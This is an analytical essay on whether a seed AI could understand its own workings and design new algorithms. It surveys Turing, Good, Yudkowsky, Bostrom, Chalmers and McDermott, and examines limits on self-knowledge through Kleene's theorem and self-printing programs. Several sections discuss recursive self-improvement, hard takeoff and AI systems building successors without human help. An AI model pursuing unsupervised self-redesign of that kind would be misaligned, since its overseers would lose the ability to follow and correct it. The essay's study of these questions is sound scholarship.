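# Seed AI: Whether an AI Could Understand Its Own Workings and Design New Algorithms

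## What a seed AI is and what understanding oneself could mean

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence built to improve itself. It starts with modest abilities, and its programmers do much of the early work. If the design succeeds, the system takes over more and more of that work, until it understands its own workings well enough to invent new general algorithms and build them into itself. The process is called recursive self-improvement when each improvement makes the system better at producing the next one. Each round of improvement produces a successor, which is either a modified version of the system or a new one.

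Researchers agree that programs can modify programs, but they disagree about whether an AI could eventually understand itself and use that understanding to redesign itself. Some think it could, much as a human programmer comes to understand a large program. Others argue that no mind can fully understand itself. Mathematical work has examined systems that change themselves only after proving that the change is an improvement. A rival approach tries many variations and keeps the ones that score well, without relying on understanding. Much of the disagreement is about what "understand" means and which part of an AI system is being understood.

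### Forerunners

The idea of a seed AI predates the term. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) asked how anyone could write a program as complex as an adult mind, and estimated that at his own rate of work the job would take about sixty people fifty years. He proposed writing a much simpler "child machine" and educating it instead. The first one would probably be poor, so an experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it. Hall (2007) estimated that bringing up such a machine would take less than 1% of the labour of programming an adult one directly.

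In that scheme the human experimenter does the understanding. But in the same paper Turing also gave the machine a share in it, writing that a machine could help to make up its own programs or "predict the effect of alterations in its own structure". He counted this among the possibilities of the near future.

In a 1951 book review, the statistician I. J. Good guessed that machines would overtake humans at about the point where a machine could do its own programming (quoted on the page *recursive self-improvement*). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity, and pointed out that designing machines is one of those activities. He expected such machines to design all the later ones, but declined to guess what principles they would use.

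Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, was more specific about what self-improvement requires. In a September 1966 passage, which Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints, he wrote that a program needs "at least a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving process" and some ability to recognise an improvement when it finds one. He saw no inherent reason why a machine could not meet both conditions, though the programs of his day could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. The second condition, which is easy to overlook, requires what is now often called an evaluator, a test or scoring program that decides whether a proposed change is an improvement. A system with a bad evaluator will accept changes that make it worse.

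### The term and its definitions

The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who later became a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. On 24 November 1999, another member of a mailing list dismissed talk of a seed AI becoming humanity's nemesis. Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Re: AI* that he had invented the term, and defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite that code and its architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to do so again, and continues until it reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes intelligent enough to create new infrastructure through nanotechnology. In an undated notice for his paper *Coding a Transhuman AI*, Yudkowsky describes a seed AI more briefly as one that can understand and rewrite its own source code.

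These definitions describe the finished article. A few years later he described something closer to a project. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a chapter that appeared in a book in 2007, calls a seed AI one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Understanding is now something the design aims at, and the young system has very little of it. It can work only on small parts of itself, using simple measures of performance that the programmers supply. The chapter also rejects the hope that self-improvement might spare anyone the work of building an intelligent system in the first place, because the method pays only once there is some intelligence to use. (It grades the understanding of code in four stages, from rewriting code without changing its algorithm to inventing an algorithm that adds to the system's own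 intelligence.)

Some later definitions conflict with this one. *Seed AI*, an Alignment Forum wiki entry by prhodes, Swimmer963 and colleagues, last updated in 2020, requires the system to rewrite its source code "without human intervention". By that wording, Yudkowsky's young system is not yet a seed AI, because programmers are still working with it. Neither is a laboratory in which people and AI tools develop the next model together, although that arrangement fits the early stage of the 2002 account fairly well. The broader reading is more useful, because a definition that covers only the end state gives no way to judge how far along a system is.

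Another version of the entry, *Seed AI* on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes seed AI by its designers' intention. According to the entry, any sufficiently intelligent being might work out how to improve itself, but a seed AI is built to do so, and self-improvement may be much harder for some architectures, including neural networks. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, so if the entry is right, they are a difficult starting point for a seed AI.

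### Bostrom's two stages

In chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the early and late stages of a seed AI. He presents the seed AI as a variation on Turing's child machine, which, as he reads Turing, has a more or less fixed architecture and develops by taking in content. A seed AI can also improve its own architecture.

In the early stages, Bostrom writes, improvements might come mainly through trial and error, acquiring information, or help from the programmers. Later the system ought to "understand its own workings sufficiently to engineer new algorithms" and new structures for its computations, and so raise its own cognitive performance. The word "sufficiently" means that the system needs only enough self-knowledge to do the engineering, so a proof that complete self-knowledge is impossible would not by itself refute Bostrom. But in the next sentence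 he refers to "this needed understanding", which makes understanding a requirement of the later stage. Anyone who thinks trial and error would also be enough at that stage has to reject this requirement, which Bostrom assumes in his description without arguing for it there.

Bostrom gives two routes to this understanding. A system might reach a sufficient level of general intelligence across many domains, or it might cross a threshold in one especially relevant domain, such as computer science or mathematics. The second route allows for a system with very uneven abilities, and Bostrom's sketch of an intelligence explosion, a rapid climb to far beyond human ability, begins with one that is perhaps below human level in most respects but has a particular talent for coding and AI research. A system's clumsiness at everyday tasks is therefore weak evidence that it cannot redesign itself, and its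 skill at programming is more relevant. Bostrom adds that attempts to build general AI might fail almost completely until the last missing component is in place, in which case we could not infer much from past failures about how near success was.

### Four senses of self-understanding

When Yudkowsky wrote in 1999 that a seed AI needs self-awareness, he specified that he meant a system's modelling of itself and not felt experience. That sets the question of consciousness aside. It still leaves "understanding" with at least four meanings:

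- Access is having a full description of oneself.
- Prediction is forecasting one's own outputs.
- Explanation is knowing which mechanism produces an output and why that mechanism works.
- Redesign is changing a mechanism and foreseeing the effect.

A spam filter can be made from a small neural network. It turns the words of an email into numbers, combines them using a few thousand weights (numbers set by training), and produces a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.5, the email goes to the junk folder. The score can be written as *f*(*w*, *x*), where *w* is the weights, *x* is the email and *f* is the fixed procedure that combines them.

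Now suppose the programmer adds two routines. The first can report any number in the file that holds *w*, and a listing of *f* is stored alongside, so the filter has access to both. The second runs a copy of the filter on each message first, so the system can predict its verdict before reaching it. The prediction is never wrong as long as the filter contains no random element.

Suppose a customer asks why the filter junked a reminder from her dentist. The filter can print several thousand numbers and confirm that it would junk the reminder again. It could also delete phrases one at a time, run each version through a duplicate of itself, and report that the score falls below 0.5 without "confirm now". That result is useful, but it only predicts how the filter would score altered messages. An explanation might be that one group of weights came to respond to pressure to act quickly because the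 spam in the training mail was full of it, and that this mechanism works on most mail but misclassifies legitimate reminders like the dentist's. The filter can't produce such an explanation, even with perfect access to its own workings and perfect prediction of its own output.

Redesign requires still more, because the system would have to change the mechanism so that the dentist's mail gets through and know in advance roughly how the change would affect the rest of the mail. A simpler method could produce the same repaired filter without any of this knowledge. It would change some weights at random, test the result on old mail, keep the change if the score goes up, and repeat. The filter would improve without anyone learning why, so improvement alone is not evidence of self-understanding. Better evidence would be a prediction, made before the test, of what a change would do and why.

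In other cases, too, someone can understand a system in one of the four senses but not in others. Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it but still able to predict its behaviour to some extent, which is prediction without access or explanation. People also lack access to their own machinery. Yudkowsky observes that you can remember a birthday party but not your hippocampus encoding the memory. Humans learned what they know about the hippocampus from outside, by studying brains.

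An AI could also study a copy of itself from the outside, as it would study any other program. Yudkowsky's chapter treats a weak AI's failure to understand itself as a failure to understand a complicated system, and holds that it makes no special difference that the system is the AI itself. If this is right, introspection (reporting one's internal states through access to them, rather than by guessing from behaviour or training text) would be helpful to a seed AI but not required.

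### The parts of a present-day system

Most of what a large language model (the kind of neural network behind present-day chatbots) can do resides in its weights, not in the source code that the 1999 definition refers to. The code, which programmers write, is comparatively short. "Its own workings" therefore covers several things with different origins.

| Part | What it is | Who or what writes it |
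|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers inside the network, running to billions in large models | Training sets them; nobody writes them by hand |
| Architecture | The plan of the network: its layers, their connections and the operations they perform | Researchers and engineers, as code |
| Training code | The program that feeds in data, measures error and adjusts the weights | Engineers, increasingly with AI coding tools |
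| Scaffold | The ordinary program around the model: prompts, tools, memory and control flow | Engineers, and sometimes the model itself |

The evaluator sits beside these parts. People usually write it, though they sometimes hand the scoring to another model.

A model that programs well can read architecture and training code like any other code and propose changes to them. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, reported that as of May 2026 Claude had generated more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebases. The figure is the company's own and covers all merged code, not just training code. A language model uses its weights to turn the text it receives into an answer, but the weights are not part of that text. Unless someone gives it the file containing them, it lacks the access to its own weights that the spam filter has. With the file, it would face the same problem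 as the spam filter at a vastly larger scale.

The parts also differ in what happens after a change. A new scaffold takes effect the next time the program runs. New training code or a new architecture generally does nothing until somebody trains a network with it, which takes a great deal of computing for a large model. The training produces a new set of weights, so a system that "rewrites itself" this way is closer to designing a successor than to modifying itself.

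### Algorithms that solve, learn and improve learning

"New algorithms" could also mean algorithms of three kinds. The first kind solves a task, such as sorting a list, multiplying two tables of numbers, or scoring an email with a given set of weights. The second kind, a learning algorithm, produces or adjusts such an algorithm from examples, as training does when it sets the spam filter's weights from mail that people have marked. The third kind improves learning algorithms themselves. It might vary the rule for adjusting weights, train a filter under each version, and keep the rule whose filter does best on mail it has not seen.

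Turing noticed an apparent paradox in machines that learn. If a machine's rules fully describe how it will behave, whatever its history, how can learning change them? He answered that the rules that change are "of a rather less pretentious kind", while others stay fixed, and he suggested a comparison with the Constitution of the United States. In the spam filter, learning changes the weights but not the training method. If we add a procedure that improves the training method, that method changes too, but the improving procedure stays fixed.

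In his chapter, Yudkowsky treats this as the test of real self-improvement. He divides any improving process into an improver and a content base, which is what the improver works on. Human culture has grown faster and faster because knowledge helps people acquire more knowledge, but their brains have stayed roughly the same. He calls such a process weakly self-improving. In a strongly self-improving process, gains in the content make the improver more intelligent.

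An AI can therefore invent a new algorithm without doing what Bostrom describes. A better way to sort lists doesn't make its inventor any smarter. A faster way to multiply tables of numbers comes closer, because neural networks spend much of their computing time on that operation. It could make the next training run cheaper, but it wouldn't change what the network learns. A better learning algorithm could make the AI's successor more capable, and if the successor is then better at finding learning algorithms, the process has become recursive.

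## The case that an AI could understand and redesign itself

In the third part of his 2002 chapter, Yudkowsky assumes that a general intelligence, however primitive, has already been built and considers what it could do with its own design. He argues that it would have several advantages over the human brain, which evolution shaped without a plan and people cannot inspect or rewrite.

### Coordinated changes

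Yudkowsky describes evolution as trial and error without any intelligence. Mutations change the lowest level of the design, selection tests the whole organism, and a new feature spreads only if it helps immediately. Evolution therefore finds a thousand separate improvements more easily than it finds two changes that help together but are harmful on their own.

His example is the genetic code. DNA specifies proteins in three-letter units called codons. There are 64 codons, but they stand for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so many are redundant. Reassigning a redundant codon to a new amino acid would widen the range of possible proteins. But that codon already occurs throughout the genome, so reassigning it would break nearly everything that depends on its old meaning unless millions of other changes happened at once. A programmer with the same problem would first replace every use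 of the old symbol, then change its meaning.

Yudkowsky argues that evolution has had too little time to rebuild the brain's older systems around deliberate reasoning, since modern humans have existed for perhaps 50,000 to 100,000 years. He therefore expects the brain to have an enormous number of good small optimisations but some gaps in its larger design. Designers who plan several changes at once could fill such gaps in a machine, and so could the machine itself once it could help with the work.

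He concedes that evolution has probably refined the brain's simpler parts more than any programming team could refine a machine's. So the argument shows only that a seed AI could make some kinds of improvements that evolution never could, not that it would start ahead of us.

### Introspection and a sense organ for code

People can reflect on their own thoughts, but they cannot observe their individual neurons or watch themselves dividing their attention or reinforcing a skill. Computer hardware is well suited to recording each step a program executes and copying its state without loss, so designers could let an AI observe itself at levels that human introspection cannot reach.

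The chapter illustrates this with an imaginary AI called Aisa, which can detect when it is using one of its heuristics, or rules of thumb. Aisa notices that a certain heuristic tends to come up in certain situations and to have certain results, and it begins to predict both. It also notices that giving one of its subprocesses more computing power leads to useful thoughts, so it starts doing that on purpose. Aisa can now use its model of itself to predict and partly control its own thinking, but it doesn't know why the subprocess works or how to build a better one. To learn that, it would have to understand its own code.

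Yudkowsky thinks people are bad at understanding code because evolution didn't prepare them for it. He compares a programmer to a blind painter who also lacks a visual cortex and has to paint one dot at a time. An AI could have what he calls a codic modality, a sense organ for code that would let it perceive a program's structure somewhat as we see objects. This modality might handle the programming language of the AI's own source code and, eventually, the machine code of its hardware. He argues that an AI with this ability might become better than people at programming before it matched them in general intelligence.

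He gives no design for the organ, and the proposal depends on human programmers first learning how to build sensory systems. The idea that a machine could be unusually good at programming has better support. By 2002, optimising compilers had already taken over most of the work of turning source code into efficient machine code, since they are fast and never get bored. Language models later became capable programmers by training on text and code, without a purpose-built sense organ.

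### Weak and strong self-improvement

A better-designed machine would be a one-time gain unless its improvements led to others. Yudkowsky distinguishes weak self-improvement, in which the improver stays the same, from strong self-improvement, in which the improver itself gets better. He counts both human culture and the evolution of our ancestors as weak. Evolution sped up because each adaptation for language or intelligence opened the way to others, but natural selection itself did not improve. He knows of no natural process of the strong kind.

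Suppose an AI rewrites the routine that retrieves its memories. If its programmers later make it more intelligent in some other way, it can improve the routine again. The programmers' improvement has then led to a second one, though not necessarily to a third. When the AI can rework only a few small components, these secondary gains will be small compared with what the programmers achieve directly.

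Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to climbing a ladder, where the question is whether an AI on each rung can see enough new improvements to reach the next. He doesn't claim to know at what point this becomes true. He also warns against predicting the speed from the growth of human culture, because human intelligence was strong but constant while culture grew, whereas a seed AI's would start very weak and improve. This limits his own case too, since there is no natural example of strong self-improvement to check his expectations against.

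### The four stages of code understanding

The chapter also discusses how well a system must understand code to help redesign itself. It divides this understanding into four stages, which Yudkowsky calls epochs.

At the first stage, a system can rewrite code without changing the algorithm. An optimising compiler might replace "multiply by two" with "add the number to itself", which gives the same result faster. The compiler follows rules that preserve the result, but it contains no information about what the program is for. Yudkowsky does not count this as real understanding.

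At the second stage, a system can use simple beliefs about an algorithm's purpose to change it. Yudkowsky's example is a stack, a store in which the last item added is the first removed, like a pile of plates. A programmer can build a stack as an array, a row of numbered slots with a marker for the top item, or as a linked list, in which each item holds the address of the one below it. The instructions for adding and removing items are quite different in each. A second-stage system understands that both serve the same purpose, so it could replace the array with a linked list if, for example, nobody could predict how large the stack would grow. In 2002 Yudkowsky judged that no existing AI could work this out on its own.

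Inventing algorithms becomes possible at the third stage, when a system can trace a connection between some simple measure of its own thinking and the algorithm responsible. Yudkowsky's measures are how fast a concept comes up when it's needed and how useful it turns out to be. A system that can trace this connection knows what the algorithm is supposed to achieve and can tell whether a replacement achieves it, so in principle it could invent an algorithm and test it. He adds that it may not be able to invent a good algorithm, or a better one than it already has. A third-stage system might produce a hundred new ways of retrieving concepts, all slower than the one its programmers wrote.

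At the fourth stage, the system has a concept of intelligence as something its parts produce together. It can connect that concept to what it observes of its own thinking, and connect that thinking to its source code and stored data. It could then invent a process that contributes to its intelligence in a new way and fit that process into the rest of the system. This is close to what Bostrom expects of a mature seed AI. Yudkowsky repeats that even at this stage, the new process might not be an improvement.

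The third stage is the first that clearly requires the system to explain its results, because the system has to know which mechanism produces them. But blind variation and testing can also produce a new algorithm, so a new algorithm alone doesn't prove that the system has reached this stage.

Yudkowsky separates the understanding of code from two other things, the kind of self-improvement a system is capable of and its share of the work. Each has a four-stage scale of its own:

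| Stage | Kind of self-improvement | The AI's share of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed routines, which soon run out of things to improve | No more help than an ordinary compiler |
| 2 | A search in which each further gain costs far more computing | Small improvements to a handful of components |
| 3 | Many small improvements always in view, but only the programmers open up new kinds | A significant part of the work, with progress still depending on the programmers' creativity |
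| 4 | Some improvements make the AI more intelligent and reveal new kinds of improvement | Much the same kinds of improvement as the programmers make, though they are better at it or have more time |

A system can be at different stages on different scales. An AI could do a large share of the programming in a project and still understand very little about why its own mechanisms work. The scale for the share of the work stops before the AI matches its programmers. Yudkowsky points out this omission and explains that researchers at the time treated the subject as taboo.

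### The argument from equality with the builders

Why expect any AI to reach the later stages? Yudkowsky argues from what its builders would already have done. He allows that there might be some barrier that prevents human designers from ever producing a general intelligence. If there is none, his argument can be set out like this:

1. Human programmers can build an AI and improve it until its general intelligence is roughly equal to a human's.
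2. By doing so, they show that human intelligence is enough to improve the AI's source code.
3. An AI with roughly human general intelligence can master programming problems that humans have solved.
4. Therefore the AI can master the problem of improving its own source code.

He calls denying this conclusion "the height of biological chauvinism". The argument has force against anyone who accepts that people could build such a machine but thinks the machine could not, even in principle, improve itself. Such a person would have to explain why a machine as intelligent as people could not do the same job.

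But "equal to a human" is vague, because most people couldn't build an AI. Teams of specialists with years of training build AIs, so an AI would have to equal such a team rather than an average person. That is a higher standard, but the principle is the same, because an AI could also study the field and work with copies of itself.

Trained neural networks raise a more serious difficulty. The argument suits an AI that people write by hand, since its builders understand the code that makes it think. The builders of a modern language model understand the training procedure that produced its weights, but mostly don't understand how the trained model works. An AI that equalled them would therefore understand the procedure too, but the argument gives no reason to expect it to understand more. It could write better training code and train a successor without being able to explain how it or its successor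 thinks.

The conclusion about source code still holds, but it no longer shows that an AI could understand itself. An AI might still read its weights better than people can, because it is faster and doesn't get bored. But that argument rests on the AI's superior abilities, and it would need evidence that those abilities help.

A proponent can reply that understanding the learning procedure may be enough. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) expects that if people produce a human-level AI through machine learning, they will probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm and get a more intelligent system. They could do this without knowing what the first system learned. If the AI makes the improvement itself, and its successor is better at making the next one, the process counts as strong self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense.

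I think this reply succeeds as a defence of recursive self-improvement, but it gives up part of the original claim. A designer who understands a mechanism can foresee what a change will do to it, while one who understands only the training procedure may have good reasons to expect a better result but has to train and test the network to find out. Yudkowsky's contrast between blind evolution and a designer with foresight then applies to the training code, but much less to the weights. The approach also relies more on the evaluator, because tests have to reveal effects that a designer who understood the network could have predicted.

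### Chalmers and extendible methods

Chalmers's remark about machine learning belongs to a more general argument, which does not depend on self-understanding at all. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence of at least human level, "AI+" for intelligence beyond the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for intelligence as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The step from AI to AI+ depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems:

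1. If there is AI, an extendible method will have produced it.
2. If an extendible method produced it, we will soon have the capacity to extend that method.
3. Extending the method will yield an AI+.
4. Therefore, if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, unless a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention stops us.

The second and third premises follow from the definition, so the argument depends on the first. Chalmers admits that some ways of making intelligence are not extendible. Biological reproduction is one, because doing it better doesn't produce cleverer children. Brain emulation, a close simulation of a human brain on a computer, may be another, since making the copy more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. He thinks programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are likely to be extendible, and that a non-extendible method would soon help people find an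 extendible one.

In this argument, people can do the extending. AI+ would follow even if the first AI did not help create it, so the argument supports the arrival of more intelligent machines better than it supports a machine that redesigns itself.

In the next step, from AI+ to AI++, the machines do the design work. Chalmers relies on a "proportionality thesis", the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation exceeds the last by at least some fixed amount, intelligence will eventually reach any given level. He also gives a version of the argument that avoids the disputed notion of general intelligence. It requires only some capacity that helps to create systems with more of the same capacity, and he suggests programming ability as a candidate.

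The thesis might fail because of diminishing returns. Chalmers imagines a 10% gain in one generation leading to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. If the gains keep halving, the total improvement levels off at about 21%, however many generations follow. There would be no intelligence explosion, even though each generation had designed a better successor.

The AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued that nobody could design a system more intelligent than humans without complete self-knowledge and a complete theory of human psychology. In *The Singularity*, a later reply to his critics with the same main title as his 2010 article, Chalmers doubts that complete self-knowledge is necessary, because machine learning and artificial evolution might reach intelligence by a very different route from ours. This is much the same as the reply about training procedures, and it works as well for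 an AI designing its successor as for people designing the first AI.

### McDermott's objection

The AI researcher Drew McDermott (2012) used a result from computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem requires as it gets larger, to argue against Chalmers's notion of an extendible method. In *Theorem (informal statement)*, he claimed that no methods are extendible in this sense unless P = NP.

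P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time required grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. In Sudoku on larger and larger grids, for example, checking a completed grid is quick, but finding the solution may not be. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast general method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has proved that P and NP are different, but most computer scientists believe they are.

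McDermott's result depends on a demanding definition. Each round of improvement must yield a program that can solve, in polynomial time, every solvable problem of a certain size from an NP-complete class, and that size must grow with each round. If the rounds themselves take little computing, anyone with a large problem could run enough rounds to reach its size and then solve it with the resulting program. This would be a fast general method for an NP-complete problem, which would imply that P = NP.

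Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who then worked at the Singularity Institute, replied to McDermott in their 2012 survey *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. They agreed that P probably does not equal NP but denied that Chalmers's argument requires the two to be equal. They argued that an intelligence explosion requires a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms humans, and that such a program could still fail on large NP-complete problems, as humans do. Muehlhauser later reported that McDermott had accepted this reply.

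The reply answers the theorem as an objection to Chalmers, but it doesn't settle the worry about diminishing returns. McDermott (2012), in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers*, also argued that ever-smaller increases can approach a limit, and that no method is extendible forever. Chalmers answered that his argument needs an extendible method only for the first small step beyond human level, and that he had defined the later steps as increases of at least a fixed size. That answers the formal objection, but a definition can't guarantee that increases of that size will continue. Chalmers himself says that his case may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, for which he has no conclusive argument.

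*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) shows how diminishing returns could stall a self-improving AI. If an amount of work *w* yields an improvement of only log(*w*), because each further gain takes exponentially more work, then an AI that reinvests the gain gets log(*w* + log(*w*)). With natural logarithms and *w* = 1,000, the result rises only from about 6.908 to about 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. Yudkowsky calls this outcome an "intelligence fizzle" and also describes two others, steady growth and an explosion.

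Later writers still disagree about which assumption is right. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that Chalmers and Bostrom both fail to support the assumption of rapid growth, which he treats as the weak point. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that pessimists who argue from complexity overlook extra resources and the possibility that a small advantage in intelligence has large effects. The dispute is about how far and how fast improvement would go. An AI that redesigned itself once, for a modest gain, would satisfy Bostrom's description of the later stage.

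### Yudkowsky's forecasts and later view

Yudkowsky's early forecasts were bolder than the 2002 chapter. In 1996 he predicted a singularity by 2021, according to Chalmers. He assumed that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. Once the researchers are AIs running on those computers, each doubling also halves the time to the next, from two years to one year, then to six months. The intervals add up to four years, after which speed would in theory be infinite. The forecast relied on hardware trends and had little to do with how an AI would understand itself. By 2010 the web page was marked "obsolete", and Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky's later work doesn't endorse the date or the hardware argument.

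In *Milestones for GISAI*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2001) planned the development of a seed AI by milestones instead of dates. He divided the work into three stages: building general intelligence, using it to help the system understand and modify itself, and raising the system's skills to human level or adding hardware until the singularity. An early milestone was getting the AI to form the concept "three" from examples with billiard balls. He still wrote that he knew how to do many things that should be enough for a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves itself well past human intelligence without much further human help. In February 2002, Yudkowsky guessed that general intelligence would take 80% of the effort of building a seed AI, self-improvement 10%, and making it friendly to humans 10%.

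In the chapter of the same year, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knew where open-ended self-improvement would begin or how fast it would then go, though he still thought AI was unlikely to stay near human level for long. By 2013 he was presenting the returns on self-improvement as an open problem. He still defended the possibility of a rapid takeoff, partly with the old argument that humans had never been able to reinvest their discoveries in better brains. But he wrote that nobody knew how hard it would be to improve cognitive algorithms, or understood them as well as the physicist Enrico Fermi had understood neutrons and uranium when he built the first nuclear reactor. Fermi built it by stacking layers of uranium and graphite, and he knew enough to calculate that a chain reaction would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers.

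## The argument that no mind can fully understand itself

Yudkowsky's case for a seed AI assumes that a system can study its own design much as it would study any other program. Some people have long suspected that no mind, however intelligent, could fully understand itself, because it would have to grasp something exactly as complicated as itself. This argument is sometimes little more than a proverb, but other versions rest on undisputed theorems, and the disagreement over those versions is about how much self-understanding the theorems rule out.

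### A model inside the thing it models

In a 1977 book, George Pugh credited his father Emerson with saying, around 1938, that if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. This seems at least partly right. A brain can model a stomach without modeling much of itself, but to model itself completely, it would have to fit as much detail as the whole brain contains into one part of itself.

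Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, makes the same argument about computers. He writes that a system needs all of its memory to model itself, which leaves none for recording the results. Adding memory doesn't help, because the model then has to cover the new memory too. A complete model would also have to contain a model of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) uses this regress to argue that nobody could exactly simulate our universe on a computer inside it, since the simulated universe would contain the same computer running the same simulation.

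The sound part of the argument rests on counting. A memory of three bits can be in eight different states. If two of those bits must describe all three, they can form only four descriptions, so some states must share one. The same is true of a memory of any size, so no part of a system can always hold an exact record of everything the system contains at that moment.

This limit applies only to a system's access to its exact present state. It doesn't apply to the system's design, because the design stays the same while the contents of memory change, and it may take up far less space than the memory does.

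### Kleene's theorem and a program that prints itself

A program can have its own complete text. This follows from the second recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. For any mechanical procedure *f* that turns the text of one program into the text of another, some program *e* behaves exactly as *f*(*e*) does.

For example, let *f* turn any text *x* into a program that prints the number of characters in *x*. Then *f*(*e*) prints the number of characters in *e*. Since *e* behaves the same way as *f*(*e*), it prints its own length. The same argument works for any other computable use of the text. In practice, as *Fixed-point tile sets and their applications* (2009) notes, we may write a program as if it already had access to its full text.

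The simplest examples are programs that print themselves. The following one, in the programming language Python, is a slightly shorter version of an example from Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The first half stores a 21-character piece of text under the name `s`. The second half inserts a copy of that text into itself and prints the result. In Python, `%r` marks where the copy goes and puts quotation marks around it, and `%%` becomes a single percent sign. So the computer prints `s = `, then the stored text in quotation marks, then `; print(s % s)`, which together make up the whole 41-character program.

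The program avoids the regress because it contains a text about half its own length rather than a copy of itself. It uses this text twice, once as a pattern for the output and once as the material that fills the pattern.

The mathematician John von Neumann used the same arrangement in the late 1940s, when he worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, his machine carries its blueprint on a tape. One part of the machine copies the tape without interpreting it. Another part follows the blueprint to build a new machine, and a controller then attaches the copied tape to it. The blueprint doesn't have to include a blueprint of itself, because the machine copies the tape directly.

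Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, considers an extreme case of self-simulation, in which a computer simulates the entire universe, including itself. He assumes that the laws of the universe are computable and that the computer can get more memory whenever it needs it. He proves that for any future moment, some program will compute the complete state of the universe at that moment, including the computer's own state. But the computer always finishes after the moment has passed. If it finished in time, its memory would have to hold a record of itself and everything else, and that record would be longer than the memory.

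One of Wolpert's examples is very simple. The computer stores the starting state of its surroundings, then only counts until the chosen moment. Afterwards it calculates the state of its surroundings at that moment and adds its own state, which it knows because it was only counting. Wolpert grants that one might call this mild cheating, but it shows where the containment argument goes wrong. With enough extra memory, a system can have a complete record of its past state, even though it can't have one of its present state.

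The most important description of a large language model is its weights. Zhang and colleagues point out that these are orders of magnitude larger than the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. This is a practical form of the containment problem. But programmers don't hold all of a large program in their heads either. They read one part at a time and keep notes, and a model with its weights in a file could do the same.

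### What a self-printing program doesn't know

A program that prints itself has complete access to its own code but no explanation of how that code works. If someone added ten thousand lines of a chess program to it and extended the stored text to match, it would print those lines perfectly without containing any information about why the chess moves are good.

Zhang and colleagues use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result, and modifies its own text accordingly. The limit is necessary because the simulation might otherwise never finish. They report a proof that a finite series of such changes can lead to any program, and they conjecture that no system can keep improving itself without this kind of self-access. The proof shows that self-reference doesn't prevent self-modification, but it doesn't show much about improvement,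 since a program that changed its text at random could also eventually become any other program. The construction assumes methods for evaluating the result and choosing the change, which are the hard parts. Zhang and colleagues note that it doesn't guarantee better performance.

Kleene's theorem doesn't answer Pugh's saying either, because the saying is about explanation. It assumes that as brains become more complex, the difficulty of understanding them grows at least as fast as their ability to understand. I know of no proof of this, and there is reason to doubt it, because an explanation is usually much shorter than the thing it explains. Anyone who understands how to add one column of figures and carry the extra digit can add numbers of any length. A large neural network repeats much the same layer design many times. People also divide the work of explanation, so no single brain has to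 understand a whole brain.

Yampolskiy gives the example of a squirrel, which lacks the mental capacity to understand how a squirrel's brain works. That is true, but a squirrel can't understand a bicycle either. Squirrels are poor at understanding machinery in general, so the example isn't evidence about whether self-understanding is a special problem.

His better point, which he calls the Munchausen obstacle, is that as a system becomes more complex, it may need exponentially more intelligence to understand itself. A system that starts out able to analyse itself completely could therefore lose that ability as it improves. This could happen, but it depends partly on which improvements the system chooses. A system that valued its self-understanding could prefer designs that were easy to analyse, though they might perform less well.

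Yampolskiy also observes that people have access to their own DNA but don't understand how it produces their intelligence. This is fair evidence that access and human-level intelligence aren't enough to produce an explanation quickly. The evidence would be stronger if people had had longer to try, but scientists finished reading the human genome only in this century.

### Predicting one's own answer

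Suppose somebody claims to have written a perfect predictor. It reads the text of any program that answers yes or no, and always reports correctly what the program will answer. We can then write a program called Contrary, which follows three steps:

1. It gets hold of its own text, as Kleene's theorem allows.
2. It runs the predictor on that text.
3. It gives the opposite answer to the one the predictor reports.

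If the predictor outputs "yes", Contrary outputs "no", and vice versa. So the predictor is either wrong about Contrary or never finishes, in which case Contrary never outputs anything. A better predictor wouldn't help, because we could write a new Contrary that used it.

The argument validly shows a limit on prediction, but it applies only when a program can run the predictor and act on the result. An outsider who sees the predictor report "yes" knows that Contrary will answer "no". The spam filter that ran a copy of itself on each message also avoided the paradox, because it never changed a verdict in response to a prediction.

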